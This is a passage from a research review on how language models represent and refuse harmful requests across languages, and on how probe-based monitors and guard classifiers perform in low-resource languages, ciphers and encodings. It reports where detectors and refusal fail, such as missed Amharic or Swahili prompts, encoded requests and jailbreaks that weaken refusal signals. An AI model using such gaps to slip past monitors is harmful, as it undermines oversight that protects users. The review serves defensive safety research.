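The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, so one can stand in for another. This does not explain why models refuse less often in some languages, which Wang and colleagues attribute to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. In Llama-3.1-8B, the silhouette score, which measures this separation, was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. Yoruba scored higher than those three, at 0.32, yet the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, so separation measured this way is clearly not the whole explanation. If both groups shifted together relative to the point at which the model refuses, the refusal rate could change while the silhouette score stayed the same.

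### Where the transfer breaks down

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training text. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, with three more such languages: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Tajik, a form of Persian written in Cyrillic; and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia.

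| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not given | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English direction therefore produced refusals, though far from always, in languages where the model had rarely refused anything. The Belarusian direction worked nearly as well as the English one in most languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own.

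A simple comparison would have hidden this failure. If a model already answers 92% of harmful Tajik requests, it will still answer about 92% after someone removes a useless direction, and the high figure looks like success. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

Δ = (*c*after − *c*before) / (1 − *c*before)

Here *c* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A rise from 0.92 to 0.96 gives a Δ of 0.5, and no change gives 0. Δ was 0.00 for the Tajik direction in Tajik and −1.30 for the Bashkir direction in Bashkir. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered *c* from 88% to 72%, so the model refused more than twice as often.

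The method may explain some of this. It relies on the difference between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, and there are few refusals in Bashkir. The signal may also have been at another layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, but the two languages were most similar at around layers 35 to 40. Tajik was most similar to English at around layers 20 to 25. A probe applied to every language at the layer that suits English could miss a signal at another layer.

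The study covers only one model. Its prompts were translated with Google's translation service. Ivanova does not speak the three target languages, so she checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She is least confident about Bashkir, which had one of the two worst results. Some of the harmful prompts may simply have become less clear in translation.

### Refusing is not the same as recognising harm

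These experiments show that one direction can control refusal in many languages. Adding it makes models refuse harmless requests as well, so it could trigger refusal regardless of what the request says. Researchers have often assumed instead that the direction represents harmfulness.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction at different tokens. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the message and the start of the reply. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts gives the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's text, and the refusal direction at the fixed tokens that follow. *HARC* (2026), a method that tries to tie the two directions together, extracts them at the same two places.

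Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction usually made them refuse without changing whether they judged the instruction harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact. Further training that made models accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

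Anthropic's researchers saw a similar sequence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for particular dangers fed into features for harmful requests in general, which fed into features for refusing. The researchers suggest that a model learns about each danger from ordinary text and that safety training later connects these dangers to refusal.

A monitor should therefore read harmfulness rather than refusal. Otherwise it will miss most of the harmful Tajik requests that the model answers. Detectors that use the last token of the whole prompt are at some risk of reading refusal instead, because that token normally comes after the user's text.

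The distinction also limits what the experiments across languages can show. Ivanova took directions from the fixed tokens after the instruction and chose them by their effect on refusal, as did Wang and colleagues, who describe their analysis as "downstream" of the point where a model identifies harm. Both sets of results are good evidence that languages share a mechanism for refusing, but only indirect evidence that they share a concept of harm. Aziz and colleagues came closer to testing for a shared concept by using one direction both to detect harm and to change refusals. They had to add more of it to make the model refuse prompts in low-resource languages.

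### Training safety at the layer where languages meet

If a model detects harm in Swahili text but doesn't act on it, training could connect the detection to the model's response. LASA, a three-stage method that Yang and colleagues published in April 2026, attempts this with safety examples in only English, Chinese and Korean.

1. Find the semantic bottleneck, where activations group by request rather than by language. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In all seven models they examined, it lay between 43% and 68% of the way through.
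2. Freeze the model and train a small network to classify the activations at that layer as harmless or malicious. The network has less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model and is in effect a probe.
3. Train the model itself to take the small network's output into account when it replies, using examples of desirable and undesirable answers.

Yang and colleagues then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests in ten languages. They compared LASA with six standard safety-training methods that used the same three languages. The differences were clearest in Swahili and Bengali, which were not among the training languages.

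| Model and test set | Language | Before training | Best standard method | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiJail | Swahili | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama, MultiJail | Bengali | 39% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama, HarmBench | Swahili | 58% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama, HarmBench | Bengali | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen, MultiJail | Swahili | 56% | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen, MultiJail | Bengali | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | Swahili | 86% | 56% | 25% |
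| Qwen, HarmBench | Bengali | 52% | 14% | 16% |

LASA's gains in Swahili are large, particularly for Qwen, where standard training almost eliminated unsafe answers in English but left about half of them in Swahili on MultiJail. In Bengali, LASA did better on one test set and slightly worse on the other. The standard methods also greatly reduced unsafe answers in Bengali, so ordinary safety training carries over to some languages without targeting specific layers.

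The results got steadily worse when Yang and colleagues trained the small network on layers nearer Llama's input or output. With the last layer, the model gave unsafe answers to 8.0% of requests, compared with 2.8% with the chosen layer and 4.4% for the best standard method. This is better evidence for a useful shared layer than clustering alone, because it measures what the model does after training. It does not show that the model was already using the shared signal before this training, since the third stage trains it to do so.

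A method can also reduce unsafe answers by making a model refuse too much. The models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation stayed about the same or improved, so they had not started refusing everything. But such tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Yang and colleagues limited their safety tests to requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a check on one model its judgments matched people's more than 95% of the time.

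LASA also depends on how well the model understands the language. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the small network classified Swahili requests more accurately in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili, though the gains shrank once the model was fairly competent. LASA had a similar limit with harmful requests written partly in emoji. With LASA, 3% of answers were unsafe when the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, but 11% were unsafe when the reader had to infer the meaning in several steps. With one of the standard methods, only 4% were unsafe in those harder cases.

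## Tests of harm detectors in languages they were not trained on

Developers usually train a harm detector on English, perhaps with a few other widely used languages, and hope that it works in the rest, because few have labelled harmful prompts in languages such as Khmer or Hausa. Several studies published in 2026 tested this by fitting a detector in some languages and applying it to prompts in others. Their results conflict, and researchers disagree about why detectors fail in low-resource languages. Some think that models represent harm well enough in these languages and that detectors fail mainly because their thresholds are wrong, while others think that the representation itself gets worse.

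### The case for a shifted threshold

Aziz and colleagues argue for the threshold. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They classed ten languages with more than 1% each as high-resource, seven with 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and six with less than 0.1% as low-resource. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Other studies use different cutoffs, and Ivanova notes that researchers use the term "low-resource" inconsistently.

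The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and two similar sets. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. Google Translate translated the prompts into the other languages. Three models answered 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each language, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource | Medium | Low | Harmless prompts refused, low-resource |
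|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |

These rates average out to the fall from 87.9% to 43.9% mentioned earlier. The worst case was Qwen in Amharic, where it refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. The true refusal rates are probably a little lower, because most of the judge's mistakes in a check of 600 replies were answers counted as refusals.

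Aziz and colleagues then tested whether the activations still distinguished the harmful prompts that the models had failed to refuse. They computed the harmfulness direction as the usual difference of averages, using only prompts in the ten high-resource languages. Scores along this direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including in several cases where the model seldom refused.

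The average score of harmful prompts was lower in low-resource languages in all three models, so many of these prompts scored below a threshold set in the high-resource languages. The same thing happened in the invented example with a threshold of 2.3.

The paper's title calls the failures "action failures, not representation failures", but its conclusion is more cautious. The results rule out the explanation that models have no information about harm in these languages, but they don't show how good that information is.

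### Resetting the threshold

Aziz and colleagues tested whether a few labelled examples could fix the detector. They took equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language and chose the threshold with the best F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They then applied that threshold to the test prompts without changing it. One or two examples of each kind often improved the result, especially for Qwen and Llama, whose original thresholds worked poorly in the target language.

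With few target-language examples, computing a new direction from them alone usually did worse than keeping the old direction and moving the threshold. That makes sense, since a new direction in Qwen requires estimating 3,584 numbers and a new threshold requires estimating only one.

Using several directions helped further. Aziz and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and trained a logistic regression on a prompt's coordinates in the ten-dimensional space these directions span. For some models, the calibration examples could come from a different language than the test prompts. With Gemma, F1 averaged 0.912 when the examples came from the test language and 0.908 when they came from another low-resource language. With Qwen it fell from 0.843 to 0.792, and with Llama it fell much more, from 0.804 to 0.628.

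Scores can also shift upward. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier that reads text rather than activations, warns of a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score. A monitor that used this shortcut would miss little harmful text in Hindi or Amharic but would raise false alarms about ordinary users of those languages.

Aziz and colleagues also used their classifier to change the models' behaviour. They added the harmfulness direction to the activations when the classifier flagged a prompt, and removed the direction otherwise. The amount added was the gap between the upper quartile of harmful scores and the lower quartile of harmless scores in high-resource languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

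| Model | Unmodified | Classifier from high-resource languages only | With 32 examples of each kind in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful prompts on average and 12.7% of harmless ones. Without them, the method made Llama perform worse than it did with no intervention. Tests on only Qwen and Gemma would have suggested that the examples were unnecessary.

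For a monitor, the classifier's detection rate matters more than the model's refusal rate. Even after calibration, the classifier missed about 9% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages with Gemma, 15% with Qwen and 32% with Llama. The models also answered many prompts that the classifier had flagged. In Amharic, it flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts given to Qwen, but Qwen still answered 52.1% of all the harmful prompts after the direction was applied. A separate monitor could have blocked the flagged prompts that the models answered.

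*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar result for Indic languages. Adding a harm direction at an early layer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of benign prompts. A random direction of the same size changed about 13%. Since the same direction was added to harmful and benign prompts, the difference must have come from something already present in their activations. This fits the view that the model's activations encode whether a prompt is harmful, but the model fails to use that information to refuse.

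### Replacing the harmless prompts

This argument is weakest in its choice of harmless prompts, because a request to write malware and a request for a pasta recipe differ in wording as well as in harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found an even simpler cue in the punctuation. AdvBench's prompts all end with a full stop and Alpaca's usually do not, so a classifier that uses only the final punctuation separates them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before testing. Such cues can survive translation, and a detector that had learned only a difference between the two datasets would then appear to detect harm across languages.

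Balani and Panda therefore ran their test of English probes twice, once on an easy version that used AdvBench and Alpaca and once on a hard version that used XSTest, a set of questions built to catch models that refuse too readily. A classifier given only the length of each prompt scored an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy version and 0.534 on the hard one, so length barely predicts whether an XSTest prompt is harmful. For each version, they trained a new probe on the English prompts and applied it unchanged to the translations.

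| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
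| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The models are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, and every figure is an AUROC. The easy version reproduces the favorable result from Aziz and colleagues. In the hard version, the probes still work in the six languages with more training text but do much worse in the other three. For Qwen in Amharic, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance (0.5).

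The best layer also changed between versions. On English, the Qwen probe did best at layer 13 for the easy version and layer 23 for the hard one, and the Aya probe did best at layers 3 and 20. An early layer is enough to recognise typical wording, but separating "kill a person" from a harmless use of "kill" apparently takes more processing. Languages often share fewer features in later layers. Because the probe and the layer changed along with the prompts, some of the drop in Swahili performance could come from reading a layer where Swahili and English have less similar representations.

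### Checking the hard test

Balani and Panda mistakenly describe XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote them as clearly unsafe counterparts to 250 safe prompts. The error seems to be confined to the description, since Balani and Panda used the 200 as their harmful class and the 250 as their harmless class, which matches XSTest's labels.

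The two versions also have different harmful prompts, although the researchers write that they differ only in how surface form relates to meaning. The harmful prompts are instructions in AdvBench and short questions in XSTest, so the drop in AUROC could come from harmful questions that score low in Swahili as well as from harmless questions that score high. Keeping the harmful prompts and replacing only the harmless ones would have separated these two possible causes.

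Poor translation is the most obvious alternative explanation for the drop in AUROC. Balani and Panda used a small translation model with 600 million parameters. They translated its output back into English and compared it with the original using chrF, which scores shared character sequences from 0 to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, resource tier still predicted the drop after they controlled for chrF, with a partial correlation of about 0.70 in both models.

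But chrF can miss the errors that matter here, because many of XSTest's safe prompts depend on English wordplay. One asks how to kill a Python process. A poor translator may choose the verb for killing an animal and the name of the snake. The Swahili then asks about killing a python, but translating it back into English restores the original sentence, so the score is perfect. Of the ten types of safe prompt, Röttger and colleagues based one on words with two meanings and another on figures of speech such as making someone "explode with laughter".

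A rough calculation suggests that mistranslation of these two types does not fully explain the drop. They make up 50 of the 250 safe prompts. If translation made all 50 look as harmful as the harmful prompts, and the probe handled the rest as well as it does in Spanish, the AUROC would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.89. To reach the 0.79 found in Swahili and Telugu, translation would have to do this to about 40% of the safe prompts, and for Amharic to nearly 90%. Bad translation could have done some of this damage. Back-translation can't settle the question, but a native speaker could by reading a few dozen of the prompts.

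Tokenizer fertility, the number of tokens a model needs for each English word's worth of text, is another possible explanation for the drop. A word split into eight tokens may be represented more weakly at the end of the prompt than a word with its own token. Languages with higher fertility tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. Once Balani and Panda accounted for both chrF and fertility, neither resource tier nor fertility reliably predicted the drop. Nine languages are too few to separate three related causes. Hindi is evidence against fertility as the full explanation, because Qwen uses 5.34 tokens per English word for Hindi and 5.16 for Amharic, yet Hindi lost only 0.069.

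The results have two further limits. Both models were small, and Balani and Panda ran them compressed to four bits per parameter, which may hurt performance more in rarer languages. The test prompts in each language were also translations of the prompts used to train the probe. When the model represents a translation almost identically to its English original, the probe can reuse what it learned about that question. This probably inflates the results for the languages closest to English, and entirely new questions might give lower figures for Spanish too.

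### What a given AUROC means for an alarm

An AUROC of 0.79 may sound tolerable. As an illustration, assume that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread. An operator sets the threshold separately for each language so that 1% of harmless prompts raise an alarm. The share of harmful prompts caught is then

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

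where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For an AUROC of 0.79, Φ⁻¹ gives 0.81, and multiplying by √2 gives 1.14. The average harmful prompt therefore scores 1.14 standard deviations above the average harmless one. The threshold sits at 2.33, so a harmful prompt has to beat its own average by 1.19, and about 12% do.

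| AUROC | Roughly as in | Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Spanish | 3.29 | 83% |
| 0.79 | Swahili, Telugu | 1.14 | 12% |
| 0.56 | Amharic | 0.21 | 2% |

Resetting the threshold for each language cannot help here, because the illustration already does that. But the illustration also assumes that every harmless prompt is a hard negative. Most real prompts are not, so a real monitor could use a lower threshold and catch more harmful prompts.

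Measured detection rates do not match the formula exactly. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in 12 small models, using 100 English examples of each kind, and reached an average AUROC of 0.982. At a 1% false alarm rate, these directions caught 79.7% of harmful prompts, more than the 74% the formula predicts. A dedicated safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 30% at the same false alarm rate, less than the predicted 44%.

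A small difference in AUROC can hide a large difference in how many harmful prompts a detector catches at a low false alarm rate. When Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the original version of one Gemma model and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions, the AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the second version's own direction. At 1% false alarms, the transferred direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1%. Studies of other languages that report only AUROC could leave failures of this size unreported.

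### Requests on the same topic

XSTest is not very hard in English. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca and set a threshold meant to catch 95% of harmful prompts. At that threshold, the probes flagged at most 3 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Schwarz then built a harder test, entirely in English, with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help deploying a piece of malware and the other for help analysing it. Language models proposed the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one.

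On the main set of 70 pairs, the AUROC of probes in five models fell from 0.996–0.999 to 0.701–0.860. With the thresholds unchanged, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Balani and Panda cite this study to support their argument but quote lower AUROCs, 0.590 to 0.690, probably from an earlier version.

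The probes could still partly distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. Within a matched pair, they scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of cases. But a harmful request about one topic often scored lower than a legitimate request about another, so no single threshold separated the two kinds well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs, the probes misclassified 23% to 33% of the remaining requests, with both kinds weighted equally. Other types of probe trained on the same data made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of legitimate requests, but only 20% to 67% of harmful ones.

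Training classifiers on the matched pairs largely solved the problem. They reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs in the three models tested. When Schwarz trained them on the 70 pairs and tested them on two other collections, they scored between 0.930 and 0.982. So the activations did contain the distinction, but the original probes had not learned to detect it. However, a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.955 when trained on matched pairs, so some words still indicated the class after matching.

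A probe can score only 0.70 in English because of how it was trained, even though nobody doubts that these models understand the English request. A score of 0.79 in Swahili is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a representation of harm in Swahili.

The study also marks how far a better probe could go. Schwarz writes the correct label as a function of three things:

*H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*)

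*T* is the text of the request, *I* is the writer's intention, and *C* is the context, such as whether the writer has permission. A probe has access only to *T*, including anything it says about *I* and *C*. Schwarz labelled what each request asks for and did not try to measure the writer's real intention or permission. The studies across languages didn't either, although some of them use the word "intent". The false alarms on legitimate malware analysis show that a probe can perform badly even when the text distinguishes legitimate requests from harmful ones.

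### Four African languages

All the tests across languages so far used machine translations of English prompts, which miss how people in a given place talk about harm. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Abigail Oppong and colleagues, comes closer to capturing this, with prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a Google Translate version of each prompt, then wrote a second version that fitted local culture and ways of speaking while keeping the harmful purpose.

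Oppong and colleagues computed the difference between average harmful and harmless activations in English, *r*_en, and the same difference in another language, *r*_L. They then measured how much of the English difference the other language retained:

retained share = (*r*_en · *r*_L) / (*r*_en · *r*_en)

If harmful prompts score 10 points above harmless ones along the English direction when written in English, but only 1 point above when written in Twi, the retained share is 10%. At layer 16, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili in Llama. Literal and culturally adapted prompts gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. Adaptation had no consistent effect on the strength of the signal. In Qwen, it weakened the signal in Hausa but strengthened it in Amharic.

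A detector can still work when its retained share is small. If harmful Twi prompts score only 1 point higher than harmless ones, but scores within each group vary by only a tenth of a point, a new threshold can separate the two groups perfectly. That would be an extreme case of the shift that Aziz and colleagues describe. But for the literal prompts, the share was negative in 6 of the 12 combinations, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, and a new threshold cannot fix that.

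These results conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found that scores separated harmful from harmless prompts in Amharic and Swahili in two of the same model families. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the conflict in Qwen, where one group used layer 15 and the other layer 16. The groups used different directions, one derived from English alone and the other from ten languages. They also used different prompts, since one set was AdvBench's blunt instructions and the other was questions corrected by native speakers. If the prompts are the cause, the machine-translated tests have been too easy. Nobody has run both sets of prompts through the same detector, which would be an easy way to check.

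The study is limited to models of seven or eight billion parameters and a small set of culturally adapted prompts. Some models produced corrupted script or switched languages when they answered in Amharic or Twi, so they may not have understood the prompts. But in at least one example, Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, which shows that it understood the request and still failed to refuse.

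### Hate speech in fourteen languages

Many countries have their own labelled collections of hate speech, so researchers can test more broadly which languages can substitute for one another. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a separate copy of LLaMA-3-8B on posts in each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. Unlike probing, this training changes the model itself. They scored the results by F1, out of 100.

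Models tested in the language they were trained on scored between 75 and 96. Scores on other languages varied widely. A model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, as high as the model trained on Hindi, although the two languages normally use different scripts. The Indonesian model scored 79 on Persian, one point below the Persian model. The English model scored 78 on French and 69 on German. But the Bengali model scored only 42 on German, and the Chinese model only 38 on Arabic.

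Bokaei and colleagues measured three factors, and transfer correlated most strongly with grammatical and other structural similarity between the languages (0.46). Its correlation with whether the posts came from the same years was 0.35, and the sizes of the collections mattered little. A developer who needs a Persian detector might therefore do better with Arabic or Indonesian examples than with English ones.

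Detection also depended on the kind of hate. Models could detect slurs and death wishes even when the training and test languages were unrelated. For example, a model trained on Persian detected a French message telling a "filthy race" to die. A model trained on Spanish detected crude insults against Chinese feminists but missed a remark that disparaged women by saying the Yang family had ruined a Tang emperor's reputation. The model trained on Korean did better on such allusions. These observations come from reading examples rather than counting them. They fit Aziz and colleagues' tests on Indonesian material, where the detectors had the most trouble with privacy leaks and misleading information, because people request these in less alarming words than they use to ask about weapons.

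When Bokaei and colleagues pooled all 14 collections for training, the scores for English, French and Spanish rose, but Persian fell from 80 to 64 and Malay from 78 to 62. When they pooled only languages that transferred well to each other, no language's score fell, and the largest gain was 6 points.

Developers of text classifiers for harmful requests report better results from mixing training languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes classifiers trained on between two and twelve languages and tested on twenty. They performed about as well on new languages as on the training languages, and most of the gain came from going from two training languages to four. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and trains a classifier on 13 high-resource languages chosen from them. The training data may explain the contrast with the hate speech results. *CREST*'s examples in each language are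 translations of the same material with the same labels, whereas the hate speech collections came from different platforms and their makers labelled them under different definitions. A low score between Chinese and Arabic may partly reflect disagreement between the two groups of annotators about what counts as hate.

### Thresholds in larger models

The probes in these studies of other languages came from models with at most nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models with 26 to 57 billion parameters in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. These were decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. Other software acts on that probability, much as a monitor raises an alarm based on a score. The tests covered 17 kinds of task in 14 languages, with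 matching questions in each language.

Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English, by 1.6 points on average in Malay and 7.8 in Tamil. The models' confidence fell only half as much as their accuracy. Du and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the answers accepted in English were correct. With the same threshold, 90.6% were correct in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers was twice as high in Tamil as in English.

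Labelled examples in the target language fixed most of this. Fifty examples raised the accuracy of accepted answers to 93.7% on average across the other languages, and 500 raised it to 94.9%. But the higher accuracy meant accepting fewer answers. At the 95% standard, the models could accept 85% of their answers in English but only 60% in Tamil, because their confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones in Tamil (an AUROC of 85.3%, against 89.5% in English). Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right about these models, since a new threshold helps but does not make up for the worse ranking.

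Accuracy hardly fell for recognising a text's topic, but it fell a lot for judging what a text implies or whether it is toxic. On human-translated examples, toxicity accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. A detector can pass an easy test by recognising that a prompt is about weapons or drugs, but a test with hard negatives also requires it to identify the writer's intent. If topic recognition carries over to Swahili and the ability to judge intent does not, we would expect the pattern that Balani and Panda found.

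Besides the training text, the choice of model made a large difference, so one model's results in a language are weak evidence of how another model will perform. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7.

Du and colleagues also found that the translator affects the result. They gave the models the same reading and inference questions in two versions, one translated by people and one by a language model. The models did better on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons. On one reading test in Tamil, the gap to English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the language model's. A developer who has a language model translate an English safety test could easily underestimate how much weaker the protection is in other languages. The effect of older translation programs is less clear. Questions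 that other researchers had translated by machine showed larger losses than the human translations did, but the tasks were different.

### How to settle the dispute

Schwarz's English results give strong reason to consider a third possibility besides calibration and representation. A model may represent harm in Swahili well, but along a different direction from the one it uses in English. In that case, the detector would need a new probe rather than a new threshold. Three measurements on the same prompts would distinguish these cases.

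| English probe with its English threshold | AUROC of the English probe | AUROC of a probe trained in the language itself | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | High | High | The threshold has shifted |
| Poor | Low | High | The direction differs between languages |
| Poor | Low | Low | The model represents the distinction weakly or not at all |

Aziz and colleagues found the first pattern with easy negatives. Balani and Panda found a low AUROC for the English probe with hard negatives, but they did not train a probe in Swahili, Telugu or Amharic, so their results cannot distinguish the second row from the third. They leave open whether the signal is weak or absent.

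The prompts would have to be better than those in either study. Native speakers should write or check them, in matched pairs like Schwarz's, and the test pairs should cover questions that were not used to train any probe in any language. A few hundred pairs per language would be enough to train a local probe on some and test it on the rest. The researchers should also ask the model to explain or translate each prompt. If it cannot explain an Amharic question, it has a problem with Amharic, and the result supports no conclusion about harm. Results at a 1% false-alarm rate would show whether the best detector in each language is good enough to use.

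An intervention on the same pairs would add a check that doesn't depend on how a probe was trained. If adding the harm direction makes the model refuse the harmful prompt in a Swahili pair much more often than the harmless one, the model must already distinguish them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found such a difference between harmful and benign prompts in Indic languages. Matched pairs would show whether the difference also appears when prompts differ only in what they ask for.

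## Ciphers, encodings, images and speech

A model can learn what Swahili and Amharic words mean because both languages occur in ordinary training text. An encoding replaces the characters of a text according to a fixed rule. For example, shifting every letter one place along the alphabet turns "cat" into "dbu". Some encodings are common online because software uses them to send files, but others hardly occur at all, and a model may have to undo the rule before its activations represent anything about cats. In Weaver's wartime story, the colleague recovered the Turkish text but could not understand it. A monitor for encoded requests depends on the model both recovering the text and understanding it.

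### How OMNIGuard works

OMNIGuard, the detector that Verma and colleagues designed for any language or modality, is the broadest test of this idea. For *N* English sentences with average activations *e*ᵢ and translations with average activations *l*ᵢ, the score it uses to choose a layer, called the U-Score, is

*U* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ cos(*e*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ) − (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *l*ⱼ)

The second term matters because a layer can give almost any two sentences fairly similar activations.

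Verma and colleagues computed the score for Llama-3.3-70B with 53 natural languages and 20 encodings, 14 of which were letter shifts. The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 for natural languages but was much lower for encodings, so the model mostly did not place an encoded sentence near its plain version. They then trained a small network with two hidden layers on the layer 57 activations from 2,800 prompts, half of them harmful, in 29 of the languages and eight of the encodings. On four collections of toxic text, accuracy was 73.4% at layer 57, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer.

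The table compares OMNIGuard with guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify prompts. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGuard | 88.3 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| AegisGuard (Defensive) | 88.1 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| PolyGuard | 94.5 | 79.2 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
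| WildGuard | 81.4 | 43.5 | 16.5 |

### What 73% accuracy means

Detectors that flag many prompts tend to score well on these tests, because five of the seven test collections contain only harmful prompts and the other two are about half harmless. A detector that flagged everything would score about 86%, and one that flagged nothing about 14%. Most of the guard models scored badly on encodings because they flagged almost nothing. But a detector that flagged a random 82% of encoded prompts would score 73%, the same as OMNIGuard. AegisGuard may likewise have scored 83% because it treats garbled text as unsafe.

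Across all the languages and encodings, OMNIGuard caught about 88% of prompts in the harmful collections and correctly classified about 76% of those in collections that mixed harmful and harmless text, so it was not flagging prompts at random overall. If it caught harmful text equally often in both kinds of collection, it flagged more than a third of the harmless text. Verma and colleagues do not give a separate false-alarm rate for encodings, so readers cannot tell from the published accuracy how much of the harmful encoded text it detected.

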